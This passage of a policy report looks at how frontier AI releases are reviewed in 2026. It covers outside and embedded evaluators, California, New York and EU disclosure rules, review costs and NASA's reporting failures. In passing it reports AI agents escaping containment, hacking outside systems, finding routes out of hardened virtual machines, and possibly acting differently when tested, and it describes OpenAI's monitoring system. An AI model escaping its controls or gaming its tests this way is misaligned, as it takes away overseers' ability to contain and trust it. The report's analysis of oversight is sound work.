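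Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Other developers may follow, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already tried a version of this, along with Anthropic, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies.

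Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that the question of who should pay them is unsettled. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. A small nonprofit has fewer such reasons but also much less money. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic has given these evaluators unusually strong powers to see and to comment, but the company remains responsible for the safety of its models and therefore decides whether to release them.

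### What the law makes developers send

Governments can compel companies to hand over information. The three main sets of rules for frontier developers differ most in whether a company has to explain why it went ahead.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | A published safety framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | A published safety framework | A safety framework, and a model report for each model |
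| What officials receive | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The framework, the model reports and reports of serious incidents |
| Reasons for proceeding | The framework describes how the company uses risk assessments when it decides | Much as in California | The model report must justify the decision itself |
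| Main sanction | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the EU's AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

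The European rules require the most explanation. A developer that has signed the code must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe what would make that explanation no longer hold, and how it reached the decision, including whether outsiders had any input. If Heron's developer had signed, officials would learn of one adviser's wish to wait only if the company chose to mention it in that account, and the public would see at most a summary.

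The EU is also the only one of the three that can take a model off the market. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. In California, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework or makes false statements about risk, but no official has to approve a release. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

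According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 leaves out the annual outside audits, shutdown capability and larger penalties of SB 1047, a tougher bill that the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check them, so officials would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

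Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, is more favourable. It treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies some means of checking their claims. But the paper finds that California still has to make basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The two assessments therefore disagree less than they seem to, since California was still building its means of checking companies' claims almost a year after the law took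 effect.

Requirements also differ between jurisdictions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's approach up to June 2026, finds that they broadly agree in outline but differ on definitions and scope. A model could therefore fall under one law but not another, and its developer could give officials in Brussels a full justification for releasing it but give officials in Sacramento much less.

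### Proposals for a power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic asked the US government for a stronger check on companies like itself. The plan in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let officials stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, without giving them overly broad powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

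In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
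5. The government would help set the pace of frontier development and could block risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps towards the five elements.

Unlike the other elements, the waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge a safety argument. An inspector only has to establish when the company finished one model and when it started using that model to build another. Evaluators could use the time to find problems, and optimistic executives couldn't shorten it. The rule would still need to define a "much stronger" model, and Anthropic's trouble with the factor of two suggests that companies and inspectors would argue about the definition.

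In interviews in 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an international body to watch for unsafe AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could in principle cover developers in every country, which no California or EU law can do, but only if governments let its inspectors in.

An official review may not give the reviewer the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up with every new model, its missed deadlines would have the same effect as approval.

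### Secrets, skills and capture

Companies worry that outsiders will leak. Each extra reader of an unredacted report is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and some of the contents could help a competitor or a terrorist. This objection is fairly weak for embedded evaluators. At least 200 Anthropic employees already read the full Risk Report, so six evaluators would increase the number of readers by at most 3%, and they agree to keep what they read confidential. The objection is stronger for government agencies, because they would hold several developers' secrets in one place. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but heavier redaction leaves less for anyone else to check.

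Another objection is that outsiders don't know enough. METR admitted in its May review that it lacked the expertise to judge whether automation was further along in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, which is one reason to use several reviewers. Governments also compete with AI companies for the few people who have the relevant expertise. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, although another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that only about five frontier developers fall within the US plan's scope, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

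An outsider's lack of skill matters more as the outsider's power grows. A company can answer a bad criticism published by an unskilled reviewer, but an unskilled regulator with a veto could block a model that defenders need, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Supporters of a veto can reply that executives also misjudge their models, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that a wrong refusal is usually easier to undo than a wrong release.

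The most common objection to Amodei's proposals is "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later used the phrase about the November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). By December, the proposals had been poorly received outside the company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

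Critics who want more regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discussed a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill. The draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

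Supporters can reply that a rule may be good even if its sponsor benefits from it, and that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. The leaked draft is a reason to read each bill closely, especially for what it would repeal, but it is a weak argument for leaving the decision with the executives, who have an even more direct interest in the result.

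Reviewers can be captured too, even if they aren't corrupt. METR can do its deepest work only while a company lets it in, and the company might give it less access after a harsh report. Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded evaluators' findings, but no law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic could end it. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have to stay on good terms with the company to keep that access.

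## The case for fewer review layers, and what review costs in time

A test team, an advisory group and a chief executive all examine Heron, the invented coding model, before it reaches a customer. Stronger outside checks could add a board vote, an independent reviewer and perhaps a government office. Supporters of lighter review agree that someone other than the model's builders should check it. But they doubt that a fifth check finds much that the first four missed, and they think few organisations count the time it takes.

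### What an extra layer costs

Delay can hurt people too. While Heron waits for approval, defenders can't use it to find and fix browser flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. If criminals will have a similar model in three months, a one-month review uses up a third of that time. This is a stronger argument against delaying a limited release than against delaying a full one, because vetted defenders could start work while the wider review continued. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects to need powerful AI for defence, but adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

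Much of the delay may be time that cases spend waiting for review to start. Suppose a review team needs two days per case and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the team starts is two days multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the team is busy. If the team is busy half the time, a case waits two days. At 80% it waits eight days, and at 90% it waits 18. Keeping reviewers fully occupied therefore causes long delays without improving the reviews, even though it may look efficient. Hiring more reviewers might save as much time as removing a layer.

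Reviewers further from the work also know less about it. The engineers who built Heron's filters know which attacks worried them. The advisory group reads a report on the filters, the chief executive reads two pages about that report, and a board member may hear only a short summary. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. However, METR's reviewers were outside Anthropic and still found faults that its own staff had missed, because they studied the underlying evidence. Reviewers who read only the previous layer's summary are much less likely to find such faults.

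Slow approval can also make each release riskier. If a team that used to release one change a week has to wait for a quarterly meeting, it will release 13 changes together. If something breaks, there are 13 possible causes, and 78 pairs of changes that might have interacted badly. Similarly, an AI company that expects a three-month review may skip a small update and wait for a much more capable model, and less of its old safety evidence will apply to the new model.

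Finally, reviewers may take less care when they know that others will look too. Heron's test team can assume that the advisory group will catch any mistake, while the advisory group assumes that the test team wouldn't have sent up a bad report. QinetiQ, the outside adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, endorsed the work without checking it properly. But removing the adviser might not have helped. The Ministry of Defence could instead have given QinetiQ a specific question to answer, such as whether leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe.

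### What lighter review looks like

Under the process DORA recommends, most checking happens close to the work. A colleague who understands a change reviews it, and the team's software records the approval. This satisfies a common regulatory requirement that nobody approve their own change. Automated tests check for faults early, and monitoring after launch catches some of those the tests miss. DORA also wants the ordinary process to be fast enough for emergencies, so that a company doesn't need a separate fast track like the one to OpenAI's advisory group.

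Senior people still decide the hardest cases. DORA advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and leaves leaders to decide when launching sooner is worth a greater business risk. For Heron, the company could write down in advance that a product manager may reword a refusal message, that only the head of safety may loosen a filter, and that only the chief executive may open the model to a new group of customers. OpenAI has a similar principle for its research. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, told reporters that its requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

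Delegation fails if people label serious cases as routine. To guard against this, the head of safety could review one in 20 routine decisions after they are made, which would not delay any of them.

Companies can also reuse an earlier safeguards report. Suppose Heron 1.1 is slightly better than Heron at writing code and will go to the same customers with the same filters. Staff could write a two-page supplement that confirms what has stayed the same and describes any new attacks on the filters. The main danger is gradual change. If each version is 5% more capable than the last, no single update looks like a big step, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model the reviewers examined. Staff should therefore compare each version with the one in the full report, not with the one before it. Anthropic's rule does this by requiring an extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable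 than those it has already analysed.

A company can also replace some pre-release review with a smaller release. OpenAI defends this approach in its account of the model that looked for ways around restrictions. It makes sense when early failures are small and the company is watching for them.

Supporters of light review can also ask for different rules on starting and stopping risky runs. Starting one might need several signatures, but a junior engineer on the night shift should be able to stop one without approval. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, but waiting for a committee may mean stopping the run too late.

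### What the software surveys found

Most of the evidence for light review comes from ordinary software. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group from outside the team, to approve changes before they go live. DORA surveys people who work in software about how their teams get approval, how often they release changes, how long each change takes to reach users, how often changes fail, and how quickly the team restores service afterwards. The researchers then look for statistical links between the answers.

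The best-known result comes from *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which found that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, released them less often and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. The book called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the data came from surveys from 2014 to 2017.

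DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* returned to the question with almost 1,000 new respondents, bringing the six-year total to about 31,000. The researchers found no evidence that teams with more formal approval had fewer failures. They also tested whether approval might make things worse by slowing teams down, so that they release larger batches less often and each failed release does more damage. The data supported this explanation, according to the passage quoted by Redgate, a database software company.

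Finding no evidence of a benefit to failure rates doesn't show that there is none, because a survey of this kind could miss a small one. The effect on speed is better supported, because it appeared in both analyses and has an obvious cause. DORA also found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get approval, so a company that can't remove a layer could still save time by explaining what its reviewers want to see.

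Other studies point in a similar direction. In Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, the firms that managed changes most effectively had a lot of automated testing and much less manual approval. Britain's financial regulator found that change boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had rejected none in 2019, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Kosli, a software company, calls such boards "risk theatre". Kosli, Octopus Deploy and Puppet all sell tools that automate parts of this work, so they have a commercial reason to promote these findings.

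Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, but that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with availability or failure rates. On this evidence, the mistake is to review every change in the same way, and careful review of the riskiest changes may still be worthwhile.

### Why the surveys may not apply to frontier AI

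Approvals could correlate with poor performance even if they don't cause it, because DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. The teams with the most fragile software would then tend to have the most reviewers. Approval could prevent some failures and still show no benefit in a survey, because those teams started with more failures than the others.

The surveys also measure a different kind of failure. In the 2019 results, the best teams had fewer than 15% of their changes fail and could recover within minutes, according to Fowler in *State Of Dev Ops Report*. The weakest teams had failure rates of 46% to 60% and took weeks to recover. An excellent team might therefore break its software with one change in ten, which is acceptable because it can quickly restore the old version. A developer of dangerous models couldn't work that way, because if a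 criminal uses Heron to rob a bank, restoring last week's filters won't bring the money back.

A survey of this size would probably miss very rare harms. Suppose that each year one software team in 10,000 causes a disaster, and that a review board would halve the risk. Among 1,000 teams, researchers would expect 0.1 disasters a year without boards and 0.05 with them. They would very likely see none in either case, and so find no difference even though the boards halved the risk.

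Automated tests are also less reliable for AI than for ordinary software, because a frontier model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A company that replaced its reviewers with tests would depend heavily on the evidence that a capable model can most easily distort.

The two kinds of board also do different work. A software board may face a long list of small changes at one meeting, while an AI company's leaders make a few very large decisions a year and can spend days on each. These decisions trade speed against risk, and DORA would leave decisions of that kind with senior people. The surveys therefore give good reason to keep routine changes to Heron away from the chief executive, but little reason to take away the release decision.

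### How long OpenAI's testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside (JikGuard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. When a reporter asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

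Some of the reduction in testing time could be harmless. Automated tests that once took weeks to build can be rerun on the next model within hours, and a minor update probably doesn't need six months of testing. But the testers, who were in a better position than most to judge, thought they had too little time.

Some tests also take a long time however many computers a company has. A developer can run 1,000 short tasks at once, but a tester with five days can't watch a model finish a week-long task. Experts who look for ways around a model's safeguards also need time to try an attack, see why it failed and think of another. As models work alone for longer, a testing period of a few days will cover less of what they do.

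None of this was light review as its supporters mean it. They want fewer people to approve a release so that those who examine the model have more time. A company that cut testing to five days but still collected signatures from four committees would have the delays of heavy review, and the committees would have too little evidence to judge the release.

### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's two pauses are the best public evidence of how much time and money safety work takes at a frontier developer. The first followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research work in which they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume. The other was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models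 intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

The delays also affected safety research. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. If it had moved commercial work first, it could have delayed the research needed to end the pause.

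Anthropic initially thought it didn't need a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic had paused some of its own training, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked it to the incident of 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, with no internet access during frontier training.

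No review layer caused either pause, so their combined 25 days don't measure how much time review takes. In both cases a model got past its controls, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen them as well as to check them. If anything, the pauses suggest how much time can be lost when a problem is found late.

Three kinds of delay are easy to confuse: waiting for a reviewer, the review itself, and fixing what the reviewer finds. Suppose an outside tester waits four days for access to Heron and finds a hole in its filters after one day, and the engineers need three weeks to close it. The release slips by 26 days, but only five of those are spent on waiting and testing. The other 21 are spent fixing the hole, and skipping the review would save them only if the company was willing to release Heron with the hole still open.

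Real reviews produce a similar mixture. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports on vulnerabilities it found in OpenAI's products. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. The company has not published how long it took to find the problems or to fix them. Without those figures, an executive who complains that review took six weeks may be counting time spent fixing the product.

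Review and repair can also alternate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program. Engineers then have to fix each weakness and test the fix.

Outsiders were still finding problems after training resumed. According to KSL, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had to spend time investigating, and OpenAI's estimate of what the incidents cost would not include their expenses.

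### A check that costs computing power

OpenAI's new monitoring adds more expense than delay. Its classifiers pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to wait for approval while the model is behaving normally, so supporters of light review prefer this kind of check.

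The extra compute of roughly 20% is a share of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power that the covered models use to produce output. The monitoring doesn't cover everything that OpenAI's computers do, so some reports made the figure sound larger than it is, such as eWeek's, which described it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even for the work it covers, the monitors would use 20 units of compute for every 100 used by the models, or a sixth of the total. The figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

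False alarms could add significant delays. If a false alert arrives at three in the morning and the staff on duty can't explain it, a harmless training run stops. If this happens every night, the staff will be tempted to dismiss alerts too quickly. OpenAI hasn't published how often its monitors are wrong, so the system's full downside is hard to estimate.

### When another layer is worth it

A simple calculation can show what the disagreement depends on. A review layer is worth adding if

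*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* × *d* + *F*

The left side is the harm that the layer should prevent, where *p* is the chance that the decision would be harmful without the layer, *q* is the chance that the layer would catch a harmful decision, and *L* is the loss from a harmful decision. On the right side, *c* is the loss from a day's delay, *d* is the number of days the layer adds, and *F* is the expected loss from false alarms, when reviewers stop something safe.

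All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose releasing Heron has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and an advisory group would catch 30% of harmful releases. The group takes ten days, each day costs $2 million, and false alarms cost $4 million on average. A second layer, a board committee, also takes ten days but catches only 20% of the harmful releases that the group missed.

| | Advisory group | Board committee |
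|---|---|---|
| Chance that the release it sees is harmful | 2% | 1.4% |
| Share of harmful releases it catches | 30% | 20% |
| Expected harm prevented | $30 million | $14 million |
| Cost of delay and false alarms | $24 million | $24 million |
| Net result | Gain of $6 million | Loss of $10 million |
| Loss at which it would break even | $4 billion | About $8.6 billion |

With these numbers, the company should keep the advisory group and drop the board committee. The committee could review as carefully as the advisory group and still not catch enough mistakes to justify the delay, because fewer are left to find and those are harder to spot.

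A larger possible loss reverses the result. If a harmful release would cost $50 billion, the board committee prevents $140 million in expected harm for the same $24 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. At $200 billion, the committee would be worth having even if the chance of a harmful release were only 0.06% when the decision reached it.

But raising *L* without lowering *p* would be a mistake, since the worst disasters are probably also the least likely. If the chance of a $200 billion disaster were one in 10,000, even the advisory group would prevent only $6 million in expected harm. The case for a second layer can therefore depend on whether the risk is 0.06% or 0.01%, and nobody can currently measure a frontier model's risks that precisely. People who favour caution and people who favour speed could disagree about the size of the risk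 even if they agreed on everything else.

The speed of the review also matters. If the board committee worked at the same time as the advisory group and added only five days, it would cost $14 million and break even. If it added only two days, it would clearly be worth having. A fixed wait like the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would cost $120 million to $180 million at the same daily rate, so it would need to prevent much more harm. A board review after the decision adds no delay, but it helps only if the company can still undo the decision.

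The calculation depends on the advisory group working just as hard once the board committee exists. If its members relax and catch only 12.5% of harmful releases instead of 30%, and the committee catches 20% of the rest, the two layers together catch 30%. The advisory group used to catch that many alone, so the company would be doing twice as much review for no extra safety.

It also matters whose losses count. If a harmful release would cost the world $5 billion but the company only $1 billion, the advisory group saves the company $6 million and costs it $24 million. An executive who looked only at the company's accounts would abolish a layer that benefits society. Those accounts also understate the cost of delay, because lost sales don't include the harm to people whom Heron could have protected.

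The calculation also casts doubt on the popular argument that a review board is useless if it never rejects anything. In the invented example, a worthwhile advisory group correctly stops only six releases in every 1,000, so there is a better than even chance that it would correctly stop none in a run of 100. A bank's change board that never rejects anything is suspicious because ordinary software fails so often. When a board is there to prevent rare disasters, a lack of rejections is very weak evidence that it isn't working.

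A company can measure *q* more directly by testing its reviewers. Staff could prepare a practice report on an imaginary model, hide 20 serious faults in the evidence, and see how many each layer finds. If the advisory group finds six and the board committee finds none of the other 14, the company should give the committee better evidence or a different job before waiting another ten days for its approval.

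## Whether reports tell senior people what they need to know

All five views rely on a senior person reading about a system that other people tested. The best evidence on how this can fail comes from spaceflight, where two official inquiries compared what engineers knew with what managers heard.

### Challenger: the warning that stayed below

Seven astronauts died when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped past one of the seals. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. After a seal came back damaged in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row.

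The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that three of the most senior officials involved in the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Under NASA's procedure, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at successively higher levels reviewed the certificates. The papers for this flight were several inches thick but contained nothing about the problem with the seals. One reason was that projects had to log and send up only "anomalies", and the booster project had decided that eroded seals were not anomalies.

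On a call with NASA the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, a senior colleague asked Thiokol's vice president of engineering to put on a "management hat". Thiokol then reversed its advice and faxed NASA a recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

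A NASA project manager, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take Thiokol's objections to the next level. Four officials above that level, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of the objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Engineers and managers also had very different ideas of the overall risk. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, says that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, whereas a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean losing about one in 300 years of daily launches.

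### Columbia: the warning at the bottom of the slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the damage was dangerous. The damage caused Columbia to break up on its way home, killing the seven astronauts on board.

This time the crucial fact did reach a briefing. The engineers had estimated the damage with a model called Crater, and one of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy reader would take this to mean that the model tended to overstate damage. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the model. That made the foam 640 times as large, although later analysis reduced the figure to 400. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested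 a better title: "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that a senior manager might easily "read this PowerPoint slide and not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". The board criticised NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers", and was surprised when officials gave it similar slides in place of reports during the investigation.

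The slides were only part of the problem. The damage briefing took 40 minutes at one level but only three minutes at the meeting of senior mission managers, whose leader hurried towards the conclusion that there was no safety issue. Worried engineers sent e-mails that never reached those managers. When the engineers asked for photographs of the wing, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without images that could have shown the damage.

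A fair objection to drawing lessons from these cases is that the investigators knew which warning had mattered, while shuttle managers saw many problems on every mission, most of which came to nothing. The shuttle would rarely have flown if managers had stopped for every worried engineer, so they should not be expected to act on every doubt. This is a weaker defence of refusing the photographs, because looking at the wing would not have committed anyone to further action.

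The two accidents also call for different remedies. Before Challenger, the people with authority to stop the launch never received the objection, so better writing would not have helped. They needed a rule that sent the objection to them automatically, or an engineer who could call them directly. Before Columbia, a clearer title and a longer discussion might have been enough to get the photographs taken.

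### What AI companies promise to tell their leaders

AI developers' published policies contain fairly little about what information executives and boards will receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

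The companies did relatively well at describing how they make go/no-go decisions, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. Their scores for the information behind those decisions varied much more:

| Company | Reporting risk to management and the board | Oversight by a board committee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% or less |
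| Naver | 10% | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% or less |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives final decisions to its board or a risk committee, but its framework contains almost nothing about what staff must report to them. The board could therefore have full authority over a model while knowing very little about what it does.

The scores measure published promises. A company might brief its board well without having promised to, or might promise to and then fail to do it. The researchers work at SaferAI, which developed the risk management framework behind the criteria, so a reader who disagrees with that framework should give the totals less weight. Anthropic's 75% for reporting reflects the capability and safeguards reports that the company has since replaced with Risk Reports.

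A good score for reporting doesn't show that the reports tell senior people what they need to know. NASA would probably have scored well just before the Challenger disaster in 1986, since its review process had written certificates, several levels of review and a senior official as chair.

Seven experts later graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers much more than frameworks, so these grades can't show whether the earlier scores have risen. Its reviewers found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and clear decision authority. They could not tell which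 internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

### How readers understand probabilities and explanations

Even when a warning reaches its reader unchanged, the reader may misunderstand it. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

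Experiments have since found the same problem in larger groups. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which use phrases such as "very unlikely" for defined ranges of probability. Readers typically placed the phrases closer to 50% than the panel intended, but understood them better when the numerical range appeared with the words.

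The position of the numbers matters too. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the probability phrases used by US intelligence agencies on 924 people online. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time on average. This rose to 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets right after the phrase. Neither a table that readers could open in a separate window nor a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase helped substantially. A glossary at the back of a long report probably wouldn't help much either.

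Numbers can also change what officials decide. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those given probabilities in words. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. A chief executive should therefore ask for numbers and ask where they came from.

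More explanation doesn't always help. In experiments with 3,800 people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output if it used only a few facts about each apartment. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. An executive who receives a detailed account of how a model works might feel better informed and still miss a result that should stop a release.

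None of these experiments tested how a board reads a frontier developer's report. Directors can ask questions, which most of the participants couldn't, and they have more reason to read carefully. But Kent's colleagues, who were experts and had discussed their own wording, still disagreed about what it meant.

### Reading one Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a useful test case because the company intended it to be candid and executives had to approve it. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. At two minutes a page, a director would need more than six hours to read it, so most directors would probably rely on the four-page summary of findings.

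The most important news in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) was that some risks had risen. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low" with less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests. A director would want to know how large these changes were, because a move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

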